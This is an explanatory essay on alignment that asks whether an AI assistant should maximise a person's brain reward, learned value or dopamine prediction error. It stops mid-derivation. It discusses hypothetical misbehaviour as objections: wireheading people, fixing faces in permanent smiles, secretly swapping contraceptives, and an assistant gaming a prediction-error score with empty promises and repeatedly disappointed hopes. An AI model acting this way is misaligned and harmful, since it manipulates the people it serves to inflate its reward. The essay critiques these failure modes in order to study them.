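# Should an AI assistant serve the brain's reward signal? The proposal and the wireheading objection

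## Why would anyone ask an AI to serve the brain's reward signal?

The reward proposal is that an AI assistant should serve a person by taking as its objective the reward in their brain, or the value their brain has learned from that reward. It belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Anyone who builds a helpful machine has to define helping, and "what the person wants" is a loose definition. People want things they later regret, want things that conflict, and often cannot say what they want. The brain has a system that scores experiences as good or bad, and those scores seem to offer a more definite objective. The main objection is that a machine with that objective would have reason to stimulate the brain directly instead of providing good experiences.

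### The assistance game

The proposal is based on a model of helping that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In what he calls the standard model of AI, engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. This goes badly if the engineers leave something out, and they are very likely to outside artificial settings such as a chessboard. Russell's replacement has three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

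An assistance game expresses these principles mathematically. In the simplest version, one human and one machine act in the same environment and share a score, but only the human knows how the scoring works. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which credits Fern and colleagues with introducing the idea, describes a shared function that assigns a number to each combination of situation, human action and machine action. The function's parameters, θ, represent what the particular human wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines a solution as a pair of strategies that together maximise the expected total of these numbers over time, with later numbers reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

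The machine cannot observe θ directly, so it begins with a probability for each possible θ and revises those probabilities as the human acts. Suppose it gives even odds to "she wants tea" and "she wants coffee", and she takes down the teapot on 90% of the mornings when she wants tea and 10% of the mornings when she wants coffee. If she takes down the teapot, the probability of tea rises from 0.5 to 0.9 by Bayes' rule. Those two percentages are a model of how her wants produce her actions, and a machine with the wrong model will draw the wrong conclusion from the same action.

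This differs from merely watching someone in two ways. The human knows that the machine is learning, so she may act to teach it. And a machine that is unsure of her objective has some reason to let her correct it. Russell cites a result that letting her switch it off never lowers such a machine's expected payoff. *AssistanceZero* tests the method on a much larger problem than the tea and coffee example, in an environment with roughly 10^400 possible settings of θ.

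The mathematics does not specify what θ is, however. Papers in this field call the shared function a "reward function", which is easy to confuse with the brain's reward signal. Russell's term, "payoff function", makes this confusion less likely. The function only records how good outcomes are for the human, and it could just as well record a wish for solitude or for the grandchildren to do well. Most researchers take θ to describe the human's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists as one of the field's common assumptions that an AI aligned to one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. This still leaves open what a person's preferences are and where one would look for them.

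### Fitness as the objective

Natural selection shaped the human brain, and it favours whatever spreads genes, so perhaps people ultimately want to spread their genes. Biologists call an organism's success at this its fitness. Inclusive fitness also counts the copies of its genes that relatives carry.

But people do not pursue fitness. The classic statement comes from the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is a mechanism that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. What a person does now depends on her inherited mechanisms and her surroundings, and selection cannot adjust her behaviour to the case at hand. Tooby and Cosmides allow that some of these mechanisms pursue goals, but only goals such as staying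 warm or protecting an infant. Their example is a woman who salts her eggs. To explain why she does, they argue, we should ask what salt-preference mechanism she has, if any, and how it fitted the need for salt and the supply of it in the Pleistocene, not how the salt increases her fitness.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, took up the idea in a 2007 post, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, taste buds steered people towards sugar and fat, which were scarce and vital. Our taste buds are the same today, but a scoop of ice cream holds more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. Yudkowsky claims that nobody who deliberately aimed at fitness would eat a cookie unless starving. That is too strong, since one cookie has almost no effect on how many descendants a person leaves, but habitual overeating can have a larger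 effect, and many people overeat habitually.

His other example, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, is contraception. People feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and the brain delivers sexual pleasure whether or not conception is likely.

The contraception example has a weakness. A post on Econlib, an economics site, points out that sex without reproduction became available as soon as people worked out where babies come from, so new technology cannot fully explain small families. The dates support this. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* (2012), a study of Finland, fertility in most European countries began to fall in the later nineteenth century, long before the pill. The typical number of children per mother fell from more than five to fewer than three, and later often to below two, while living standards rose. Yet this hardly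 supports the view that people aim at fitness. If couples knew how to have sex without children and had the means to raise more children, but still had fewer, they were not aiming to have more.

It is still an open question whether small families serve fitness, intended or not. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) describes several hypotheses, including "adaptive lag", on which selection never shaped people to choose the best family size and contraception exposed the gap. Others tie low fertility to investment in skills and inherited wealth. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (2016) reports that many evolutionary demographers think modern low fertility may be adaptive, because a few well-educated children may do better than many neglected ones. In an older dispute about behaviour, Tooby and Cosmides's *The Past Explains the Present* (1990)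 quotes the biologist Robin Dunbar's suggestion that varied social strategies all express one deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible to maturity. Tooby and Cosmides reply that writers in this tradition confuse the process that built the organism with the organism's own goals.

Most of this dispute doesn't matter for the assistance game. A couple who stop at two children may or may not leave more great-grandchildren than a couple who have six. Either way, an assistant that calculated that six was better and secretly replaced their contraceptives with fakes would not be helping them. It would be ignoring the clearest evidence of what they want, which is that they use contraception.

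### Reward as a signpost

If people do not aim at fitness, selection must have given them something else to guide their behaviour. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky explains that no early animal could work out that eating fat in autumn would let it survive the winter, mate in spring and raise young in summer. But selection could produce a brain in which fat tastes good, and then the animal only had to learn where the fat was. The taste was linked to reproduction over the long run, but the animal only had to grasp its link to what it did in the next minute. When human ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things that already felt rewarding.

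Yudkowsky thinks a creature that reasoned purely about its own reproduction is possible in principle, but that natural selection was too slow and piecemeal to rebuild the brain that way. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that no computational system could have reproduction as its overall goal. On both accounts, humans have many particular rewards and no such goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* illustrates the division of labour between evolution and learning with a refrigerator. Evolution supplied the author's hunger, and he worked out that opening the fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese would deal with it. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar division between two nested processes. Reproductive success is a slow outer test that is correct by definition, and it trains a fast inner learner that may well be mistaken.

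In the second chapter of *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell similarly describes the reward system as internal signalling that depends on dopamine and links good and bad stimuli to behaviour. It makes animals seek sweet food and avoid pain, and through learning it can attach desire to things like money that bring benefits only later. Since an organism can hardly calculate which actions will spread its genes, evolution has provided what Russell calls "signposts".

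Pursuing reward sometimes reduces an animal's evolutionary fitness. Russell's examples are drugs, vast quantities of sugary drinks and video games for eighteen hours a day, and he adds that a person with direct electrical access to the reward system would probably self-stimulate until death. He also says that the pygmy three-toed sloth, which lives on a small island off Panama, appears to be addicted to a Valium-like substance in the mangrove leaves it eats and may be going extinct. The argument does not depend on the sloth, since the human examples already support it. Russell concludes that built-in learning mechanisms give "only a crude hint" of how an action will affect long-term fitness, but that in natural environments an animal that learns to get more reward will usually leave more descendants.

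### Russell's own target

Russell wants machines to satisfy a person's preferences over whole future lives, not to serve the reward system. He discusses reward in that chapter as part of his account of how intelligence originated.

Russell explains preferences with a thought experiment in which you watch two films, each showing a future life you might lead in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience. He claims you could say which life you prefer, or that you are indifferent. Your preferences can extend to other people's lives, and he says it is perfectly rational to want a life of self-denial spent reducing the suffering of others. Someone who wants that life may prefer the film that contains less reward for her. In a passage that Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell describes the machine's job as learning to predict "which life that person would prefer", while remaining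 aware that its predictions are uncertain and incomplete.

Economists and AI researchers often write the worth of a life as a sum of rewards, one for each event. Russell traces the habit back at least to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and shows that it rests on an assumption called stationarity, which is that if two futures begin with the same event and you prefer one of them, you still prefer it once that event has happened. This implies that the worth of any sequence of events is the sum of the rewards attached to each, perhaps discounted over time. Russell denies that a rational agent has to satisfy the assumption, and notes that it rules out changes in preference, though people's preferences plainly do change. Even where the assumption holds, "reward" in that sum means a number that represents a preference, and nobody has shown that the number matches any activity in the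 brain.

The film test has its own problems. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the book, objects that the possible lives are too many and too detailed for a person to take in. Even a computer would have to simplify them to choose among them, and it is unclear where to start. Russell has a partial answer: to avoid catastrophe, people need only recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it in detail. That does not give an assistant a target for everyday help. Russell also concedes, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that changing preferences are an unsolved problem, and that designers must keep a machine from changing people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

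One argument for serving reward is that it actually occurs in the brain at a particular time, whereas preferences over lives are hypothetical. Nobody watches films of the lives they could lead. Reward has also helped form the preferences a person would use to judge those films.

### A child and a bakery

The proposal's terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system uses rewards and penalties to learn which actions to take. A child's first visits to a bakery illustrate each one.

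A person is born with a disposition to find sugar and fat good and burnt fingers bad. Her *reward function* is the innate rule her brain uses to assign worth to what it perceives, for the purpose of learning. The *reward signal* is the activity this rule produces in her brain at a given moment, such as when she bites into a bun. On her first visit to the street corner where the buns are sold, the smell means nothing to her. After several visits it excites her, because her brain has learned to estimate how much reward will follow from standing there. This estimate is part of her *value function*, and her brain corrects it using the gap between the reward she expected and the reward she got.

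In the standard mathematics, the value of a situation is the expected sum of future rewards, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. If the bun is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, the value is 10 at the counter, where the bun comes next. It is 9 one step earlier, at the door, and 8.1 at the corner. The corner has value because it leads to the bun, even though she gets no food there.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of the assistance game in which the human is in her position. The human chooses among slot machines (the "bandit" of the title) and learns which ones pay well only by playing them. The robot sees which machines she plays but not what she wins. Chan and colleagues found that the people who play best alone are not always the easiest to help, because a player whose choices reveal her winnings gives the robot more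 information. The winnings are numbers in a game rather than brain signals, but the robot's task is close to the one the reward proposal would set, because it must use the human's behavior to increase a reward that only she receives.

As the child grows up, she comes to care about the bakery for reasons that have little to do with sugar. She knows the baker, and she would sign a petition to keep the shop open even if she had given up buns. Concerns like these, which she has developed through reward, culture and reflection, are her *learned values*. If an electrode or a drug set off the same activity in her brain as the first bite of a bun, that would be *wireheading*, which means raising the reward signal directly, without the things that normally cause it.

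An assistant could serve the brain activity during her first bite, the estimate that makes her hurry at the corner, or the concerns that would lead her to sign the petition. Should it serve any of these? If a capable assistant did, would it walk her to the bakery or stimulate her brain with an electrode?

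## Who has proposed reward or learned value as the target, and what is the case for it?

Few writers, if any, want an AI to maximise the raw dopamine signal in someone's brain. Those who propose reward as a target usually mean the innate reward function, or the values the brain has learned from it. An older plan used the happiness visible on people's faces. Some of the most useful work comes from researchers who were trying to explain animals and did not propose a target for AI.

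### How a reward function comes to stand in for fitness

Russell's image of rewards as signposts has a mathematical counterpart in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009). They asked which reward function a learning creature should be born with if only its fitness ultimately matters.

Suppose an agent could start life with any reward function r from a set of candidates. It lands in an environment picked at random from some range, learns to get as much reward as it can, and leaves behind a history h of everything that happened. A fitness function F gives that history a score. The optimal reward function, r*, is the candidate with the highest expected score:

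r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

The expectation is an average over the environments the agent might face. The agent cannot access F and learns only from r. Whatever holds in every environment, such as the need for water, can go into the reward function. The agent has to learn whatever varies, such as where the water is, and it stores what it learns in its value function.

In their first simulation, Singh and colleagues put agents on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. It gained nothing for drinking, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one subtracted 0.05 for each step the agent was hungry and thirsty, but only 0.01 for each step it was hungry and not thirsty, which gave it a reason to drink. Every function that beat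 the best one based on fitness alone penalized thirst. But some functions rewarded relief from thirst so heavily that the agents did not eat often enough.

Their other simulation models something like childhood. Each world held two boxes, and an agent could eat only by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one condition, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in the first 10,000 steps could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.05 on most steps but −0.01 when a box was half open. This small difference taught young agents to open boxes even when there was no food in them. When the food arrived, they could eat it at once, and their fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents whose reward depended on fitness alone had to start learning about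 boxes at step 10,000.

Singh and colleagues conclude that play and exploration are probably primary rewards, which evolved because they brought benefits later. They also cite extensive psychological evidence that people and animals do not explore merely because exploring once got them food. This matters for the reward proposal because innate reward may cover much more than eating, sex and avoiding pain.

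The simulations don't show that evolution found the best reward function for humans. Singh and colleagues searched a grid of possible values exhaustively, whereas natural selection makes small changes to what is already there. A reward function is also best only for a particular range of environments. Agents rewarded for opening boxes would presumably keep opening them even if the boxes were always empty, much as people keep eating ice cream when they don't need the calories.

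This result alone also doesn't support any advice about AI. If fitness is a poor objective for an assistant, we have little reason to choose a target because it is a good stand-in for fitness.

### Values as concepts with feelings attached

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the optimal reward function as a step towards a definition of human values that an AI could work with. Sotala first rejected the usual definition from economics and decision theory, in which a preference is in effect a function that takes the state of a person and of the world and returns a choice. Economists like this definition because they can build models from observed choices without knowing the reasons behind them. Sotala thinks that leaving out the reasons makes it a bad definition of what people value.

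Sotala's most striking example is a test for young children called "Less Is More". A child sees one tray with five treats and one with two, and knows that she will get the tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway and get two. Someone who infers their preferences from their choices would conclude that they prefer two treats to five. Addicts raise a similar problem, because they may want a drug and also want not to want it. Sotala adds that choices do not reveal whether a person enjoyed what she chose.

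These cases are a stronger objection to inferring preferences directly from behaviour than to Russell's account, in which preferences are comparisons between whole lives. The addict can prefer a life in which she is clean, and the child can surely prefer one with five treats.

Another of Sotala's examples is harder to answer with films. American law traditionally gave landowners unlimited control of the air above their land. Aeroplanes made this unworkable, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. Landowners lost little that they cared about, but recognising this requires knowing why they wanted control of the air. A machine that had recorded only that landowners prefer unlimited ownership would have kept the old rule and stopped airlines from flying.

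Sotala therefore suggests that human values are "concepts which abstract over situations in which we've previously received rewards". In the bakery example, the counter, the door and the street corner look nothing alike, but they all lead to a bun. Grouping them is useful because what the child's brain learns about one will help with the others. The resulting concept, "the bakery", takes on some of the value of the buns, and she comes to value it for its own sake. Sotala proposes that the brain stores this value at least partly as affect, the immediate good or bad feeling that comes with a thought. Some concepts would lose their appeal if the original reward stopped, while others would keep it, like the bakery for a grown woman who no longer eats buns.

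Sotala has some evidence for each part. DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which learned from reward, came to represent *Space Invaders* screens of similar value in similar ways, even when the screens looked different. A survey of American adults found that the feelings people associated with nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, independently of their general worldview. Feelings also spread from one situation to the ones that lead to it. Someone who is afraid of snakes may avoid the zoo, then become anxious about meeting anyone who might invite him there. This evidence fits the theory but would also fit several others, and Sotala concedes that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions.

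People can want things without liking them, so affect alone cannot represent the whole value function. Sotala focuses on liking because things that people want but do not like seem closer to compulsions than to values, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. This claim differs in kind from the rest of his argument. A value function is supposed to help explain what people do, and compulsions explain that as well as pleasures do. He leaves compulsions out because they do not seem to deserve an assistant's help. Most people would probably agree, but that judgment depends on a view about what is good for a person, which the brain's value function does not supply.

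An AI that used this definition would find out what rewards a particular person, map her concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. If it was unsure about an unfamiliar scenario, it could estimate how much reward she would get from living in it, and so how she would come to value it. The AI might raise that estimate by rewriting her brain, so Sotala adds that her existing values would have to approve of its methods. The map's main attraction is that it describes how values change. An AI with a working model of how she comes to value things might be able to warn her that she was about to do something her future self would regret, which it could not predict from a list of her current preferences alone.

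The framework still does not solve the problem that Sotala began with. It can represent an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but he admits that it does not fully explain why people act against such wishes. He thinks it would need to include separate modules in the mind that pursue short-term and long-term reward.

### Preferences as the estimates of a critic

A broader view equates human preferences with the estimates of one learning system. Many reinforcement learning programs have an actor, which chooses what to do, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow and trains the actor accordingly. Neuroscientists have compared the actor to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions, and the critic to the dopamine system and related areas such as the amygdala. If the comparison holds for all human decisions,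 then saying that a woman values freedom means that her critic estimates a high reward for plans she expects to make her free.

Some findings suggest that the system handles more than food. Social approval and money produce similar activity in the human striatum, which is part of the basal ganglia. Dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to advance information about a drink of water, even when the information doesn't change how much water the monkeys get. However, most of the good evidence comes from animals predicting a simple reward a few seconds ahead, so extending it to political ideals is a guess, though not an unreasonable one.

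The idea would appeal to someone designing an assistant. If a single system produces a person's preferences, then there is a definite answer to what she wants, at least in principle, and the assistant does not have to reconstruct it from her inconsistent behaviour.

Heroin is a problem for this view. A woman who has never tried it and doesn't want to would still have a large reward response to the drug, so a machine guided only by her reward circuitry would favor giving her some. Her aversion comes from what she has learned, and much of that learning may be in the actor rather than the critic. The obvious reply is that the critic learns too, so it assigns a low value to taking heroin when she pictures withdrawal and stealing to pay for the next dose.

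The reply seems right for a person who thinks ahead, but it changes the target. The assistant would now serve a learned estimate, and would have no separate reason to serve the innate reward that trained the estimate. The reply also doesn't cover what the assistant should do if the woman took heroin once and her estimate went up.

If merely thinking about freedom triggered reward, people could spend all day thinking about it and never do anything to get it. Presumably the critic learns to discount daydreams, because picturing dinner doesn't relieve hunger.

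### Machines that learn from smiles

Fifteen years before Sotala, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) that machines be rewarded for outward signs of human happiness. He thought that laws for robots would always be ambiguous and that a very intelligent machine would find the loopholes, so he wanted machines to have innate emotions that would guide their learning. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into more intelligent machines as a source of reward, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. The machines could also learn to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and take their reward from the predictions.

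Hibbard himself warned that a machine that maximised average human happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, since this would raise the average. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, because a mother values each child and gives her energy where it is needed. He did not explain how to turn this model into a reward.

Yudkowsky objected that a machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard accuses him of caring more about drama than truth. He points out that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human face, and argues that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than any human and so would not confuse the two.

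Yudkowsky answers in *Magical Categories* that the machine need not be fooled. If its training examples of "smile" are three smiling people, and its counterexamples are some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, then "human smiles" and "human smiles and molecular smiley faces" both fit perfectly. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. No feasible set of examples narrows these down to one. How the machine sorts a new picture therefore depends on how it generalises, which may differ from how its designers do.

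Hibbard is right that a machine can learn to exclude smiley faces if someone includes them among the counterexamples. But someone has to think of including them, along with everything else a powerful machine could one day make. Ordinary training photographs would contain few of these things.

The other objection in *Magical Categories* is simpler and more important for the reward proposal. Even if the machine's idea of a smile matches Hibbard's exactly, it has to please people to get smiles only while it is weak. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix their faces in a permanent smile. In 2004 Hibbard changed the plan so that expressions of human agreement would help to define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine could then mass-produce imitations of people agreeing. Hibbard also said he meant long-term satisfaction with life, not drug-induced ecstasy. That is a better description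 of happiness, but the machine would still have to judge satisfaction from what people express, and it could learn to produce the expression without the satisfaction.

This is a reason to look for the target in the brain instead of the face. A molecular smiley face has no reward signal, and fixing someone's mouth in a smile does not make her life more rewarding, so an assistant that served brain reward would have no reason to do either. It might still find an equivalent trick in the brain, such as stimulating the reward signal directly.

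### Would a life high in reward be a good life?

A target can be definite and hard to fake but still be bad for the person. In *AI alignment and human reward*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2021) notes that humans value things in several ways, through their desires and preferences and, if they learn by reinforcement, through their reward functions. An AI could learn any of these. To choose among them, Butlin proposes that a set of someone's values is a good target only if a life that scored highly on those values would be good for her.

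Butlin means the innate reward function, in which food, sex and some kinds of social contact count as positive, and injury and illness as negative. Ice cream, books and particular friends are excluded because people have to learn to value them. Learned values also affect what a person learns next, so if the reward function were not limited to innate rewards, it would include nearly everything she cares about.

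Butlin argues for this target on the grounds that the reward function describes a person's most fundamental values. Her other values came from it and would have been different in other circumstances. A girl who grows up without books may never want any, but on this view she has the same basic dispositions as a girl who reads all day. An assistant guided only by her desires would have no reason to bring her a book, but one that served her reward function might.

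The argument's weakness is that "fundamental" here means that a value came first in learning, which doesn't show that it should take priority now. Suppose a man took up chess as a boy because his father praised him for it. Praise is the more fundamental value in Butlin's sense. But if an assistant found him a hobby that earned more praise and threw out his chessboard, he would have good reason to complain.

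Butlin also checks what a high-reward life would contain against a list of things philosophers have thought good in themselves. The list has experiential goods (pleasure, happiness and aesthetic experience), social goods (friendship and virtue), and what he calls perfectionist goods, such as knowledge, achievement, developing one's abilities, and excellence in play and work.

If people get high social reward only from real friends and relatives, then a life high in reward would include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. Butlin expects that happiness would follow if life went well in other ways. Perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing, since a well-fed person with a loving family might never learn or achieve very much.

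Butlin cites psychologists who have argued that humans want to learn, explore, play and reach goals for their own sake, and some computer scientists who explain part of this by claiming that progress in learning is itself rewarding. If they are right, a high-reward life would also involve gaining knowledge and developing abilities. Butlin thinks other innate rewards may make achievement and excellence part of such a life too. The boxes simulation gives this some support by showing how selection could favour a reward for practising skills long before they are useful.

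This is probably the best part of the case for the reward function, but it leaves some gaps. Progress in learning can come from mastering a pointless video game as well as from medicine or music. Butlin does not say where virtue would come from. If food and company are easier to provide than knowledge, an assistant that maximised total reward might provide a great deal of food and company and little knowledge. The case also depends heavily on the assumption about real friends, which Butlin himself questions. One of his reasons is that it is unclear where the learning agent ends and its environment begins, and so whether direct stimulation of the brain would count as reward.

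### Do people have a single reward function?

Butlin also doubts that humans have a single reward function. Researchers widely accept that people use more than one system to learn what is valuable. If each system has its own reward function, an assistant would have to decide which to serve, or how to weigh them. Reinforcement learning may also be a poor model of how humans value things, in which case people may not have reward functions at all.

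For this last possibility he cites *Where does value come from?* by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, psychologists at Oxford. The paper begins with what they call the reward paradox. A video game gives the player points, but nothing in nature does this for an animal. The animal gets the taste of an apple or the warmth of an embrace, and has to work out for itself how good these are.

The paradox is not a serious objection by itself. Singh and colleagues accept that all reward arises inside the organism, and they treat the part of the animal that produces reward as part of the environment from which the rest of the animal learns. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that evolution has supplied dedicated mechanisms for needs such as hunger.

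Juechems and Summerfield's stronger point is that the value of an outcome depends on context. A hamburger is worth more to a hungry person, and a theorist can account for this by making reward depend on hunger, as Singh and colleagues did with thirst. But the hamburger is also worth less to someone nervous about an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. Juechems and Summerfield think moods and moral attitudes are much harder to treat as external facts to which a fixed reward function responds.

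They also point out that natural rewards accumulate. Points in a game usually vanish once the program has learned from them, but a meal stays in the body and wages stay in the bank. Both change what the person needs next. Laboratory researchers often avoid this by ending the session when a monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work for water.

As an alternative, Juechems and Summerfield adapt a theory of hunger and thirst in which the animal has a set point for each need and tries to reduce its overall distance from them. Suppose an animal is one unit short of food and three units short of water. Its straight-line distance from its set points is √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. One unit of water would reduce the distance to 2.24, while one unit of food would reduce it only to 3, so the water is worth 0.93 to the animal and the food 0.16. After three units of water, food is worth more, and a fourth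 unit of water would take the animal past its set point and increase the distance. If thirst is the only need that varies, as in many experiments, the reduction in distance behaves just like a reward, which would explain why reinforcement learning fits the laboratory data so well.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people acquire similar set points for things like financial stability, physical health and moral worth. Unlike an assistant that maximised reward, one that accepted this view would help a person reach her set points and then stop.

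This account has to explain where acquired set points come from, and de Font Reaulx objects in a set of slides on theories of reward that it leads to a regress. People seem to gain new ultimate goals by learning, but learning needs an aim, and the ultimate goals were supposed to provide it. One way to stop the regress is to say that the first set points, such as those for food and warmth, are innate and that later ones develop from them. This is close to Butlin's innate reward function, except that it includes several needs instead of one quantity and has no obvious rule for weighing them when they conflict.

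## Which brain quantity would the assistant be serving?

Even if people do have a single reward function, an engineer who wanted an assistant to serve it would still have to decide what the assistant should measure. An obvious candidate is dopamine, a chemical messenger that people often call the brain's reward signal. But in the bakery example, "reward signal" could mean the reward from the bun, the learned value of the street corner, or the reward prediction error, which is the gap between the reward the child expected and the reward she got.

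An assistant would act differently depending on which quantity it served. If it maximised reward, it would get her buns whether or not she expected them. If it maximised learned value, it would keep her in places where she expects buns, and it would not have to let her eat any until she learned that none were coming. If it maximised prediction error, it would bring her buns when she expected none, and it would gain nothing by bringing one she fully expected. On the usual account, brief bursts of dopamine encode prediction error, though dopamine also contributes to wanting.

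### The burst that moves from the juice to the light

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997), the classic statement of this account, compares recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys with a learning algorithm from computer science.

In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. In other recordings, juice that came half a second early or late set off a burst again.

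The juice was just as real after training as before, so the bursts cannot simply measure reward. They do not simply measure learned value either, because the monkey went on expecting juice after the burst at the light had ended. The quantity that fits is the prediction error, δ (delta):

δ_t = r_{t+1} + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here s_t is the situation at time t, V is the value function, r_{t+1} is the reward that arrives on the next step, and γ is the discount factor. Schultz and colleagues label the reward r_t, which changes only the numbering. The error is the reward the monkey has just received, plus the reward it now expects, minus the reward it expected a moment ago. The monkey cannot tell when the light will come on, so the light raises its expectations and produces a positive error. When the juice then arrives as expected, the error is zero. If no juice comes, the error is negative.

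The bursts contain little information about what the reward was. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons responded, and they responded the same way to a morsel of apple as to juice. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal with no other information might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. An assistant that could read only this signal would have a similar problem, since it could tell that something had gone better than expected but not what.

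### What the errors add up to

Imagine that an assistant's score for a day is the sum of the prediction errors in a person's brain, from step 0 to step T. Schultz and colleagues do not calculate this total. The derivation below is not theirs or any other cited author's, but it needs only the definition of δ. Multiply each error by γ once for every step of delay, and add them up from t = 0 to T − 1:

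Σ γ^t δ_t = Σ γ^t r_{t+1} + Σ [γ^{t+1}V(s_{t+1}) − γ^t V(s_t)]

In the last sum, every value between the start and the end of the day appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, which leaves:

Σ γ^t δ_t = Σ γ^t r_{t+1} + γ^T V(s_T) − V(s_0)

The total error is therefore the discounted reward the person received, plus what she expects at the end of the day (discounted), minus what she expected at the start. Rises and falls in her expectations in between don't change the total.

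In this example, the treat is worth 4, and γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. She starts the day expecting nothing in every row except the last.

| What happens | Error at the announcement | Error when the treat is due | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treat arrives unannounced | no announcement | +4 | 4 |
| The assistant announces it and it arrives | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| The assistant says the odds are even and it arrives | +2 | +2 | 4 |
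| The assistant announces it and it never arrives | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| The assistant announces it, but the day ends before it is due | +4 | not counted | 4 |
| She has expected it since before the day began, and it arrives | no announcement | 0 | 0 |

A treat yields a total error of 4 whether or not the assistant announces it. The assistant can score more than the real reward only if she expects more at the end of the day than at the start (if γ is below 1, the final expectation also has to be large enough to make up for the discounting). With an empty promise just before midnight, the assistant would score 4 without providing anything. The negative error would come the next day, when she started out expecting a treat that never appeared. An assistant that cared only about today's score would therefore have a reason to make the promise, while one that cared equally about both days would gain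 nothing from it. After a while she might stop believing such promises, and they would no longer raise her expectations.

Even an honest assistant would get no credit for being dependable if it were scored by the last row of the table. If it brings her a treat every day and she has come to expect it, each day's total is 0, the same as on a day when she expects no treat and gets none. This holds in general, because someone whose predictions are right has an average error of zero.

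The derivation also assumes that a dip in dopamine counts as much as a burst. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) notes that in recordings, dips are weaker than bursts for errors of the same size. Suppose that an error of −4 registers as only −2. Then each broken promise would add 4 − 2 = 2 to the assistant's score, even with her disappointment counted. An assistant scored on measured dopamine could therefore raise its score by repeatedly raising her hopes and letting her down, as long as she kept believing it.

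### Happiness and expectations

Most people care more about feeling happy than about their dopamine neurons. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested whether happiness depends on expectations in a similar way. They had 26 volunteers in a brain scanner each make 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the volunteers moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, and the researchers converted its position to a score from 0 to 100.

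The volunteers started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average. Their happiness did not rise with their money. It averaged 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference small enough to be chance. What did explain the ratings was the recent history of expectations and errors:

Happiness_t = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

The sums run over all the choices j up to the present one, t. CR is the amount the volunteer took if she chose the certain option. If she gambled, EV is the gamble's expected value, or average payout, and RPE is the prediction error, the actual payout minus that average. The w's are weights that Rutledge and colleagues fitted to each person's ratings, and w₀ is her baseline. In this equation γ is a forgetting factor that shrinks the influence of past events instead of future ones. It averaged 0.61, so £1 won five choices ago had about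 8 per cent of the effect of £1 won just now. On average, the model accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings.

All three weights were positive, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values. This has a consequence that is easiest to see by writing R for the payout of a gamble and combining its two terms:

w₂EV + w₃(R − EV) = w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)EV

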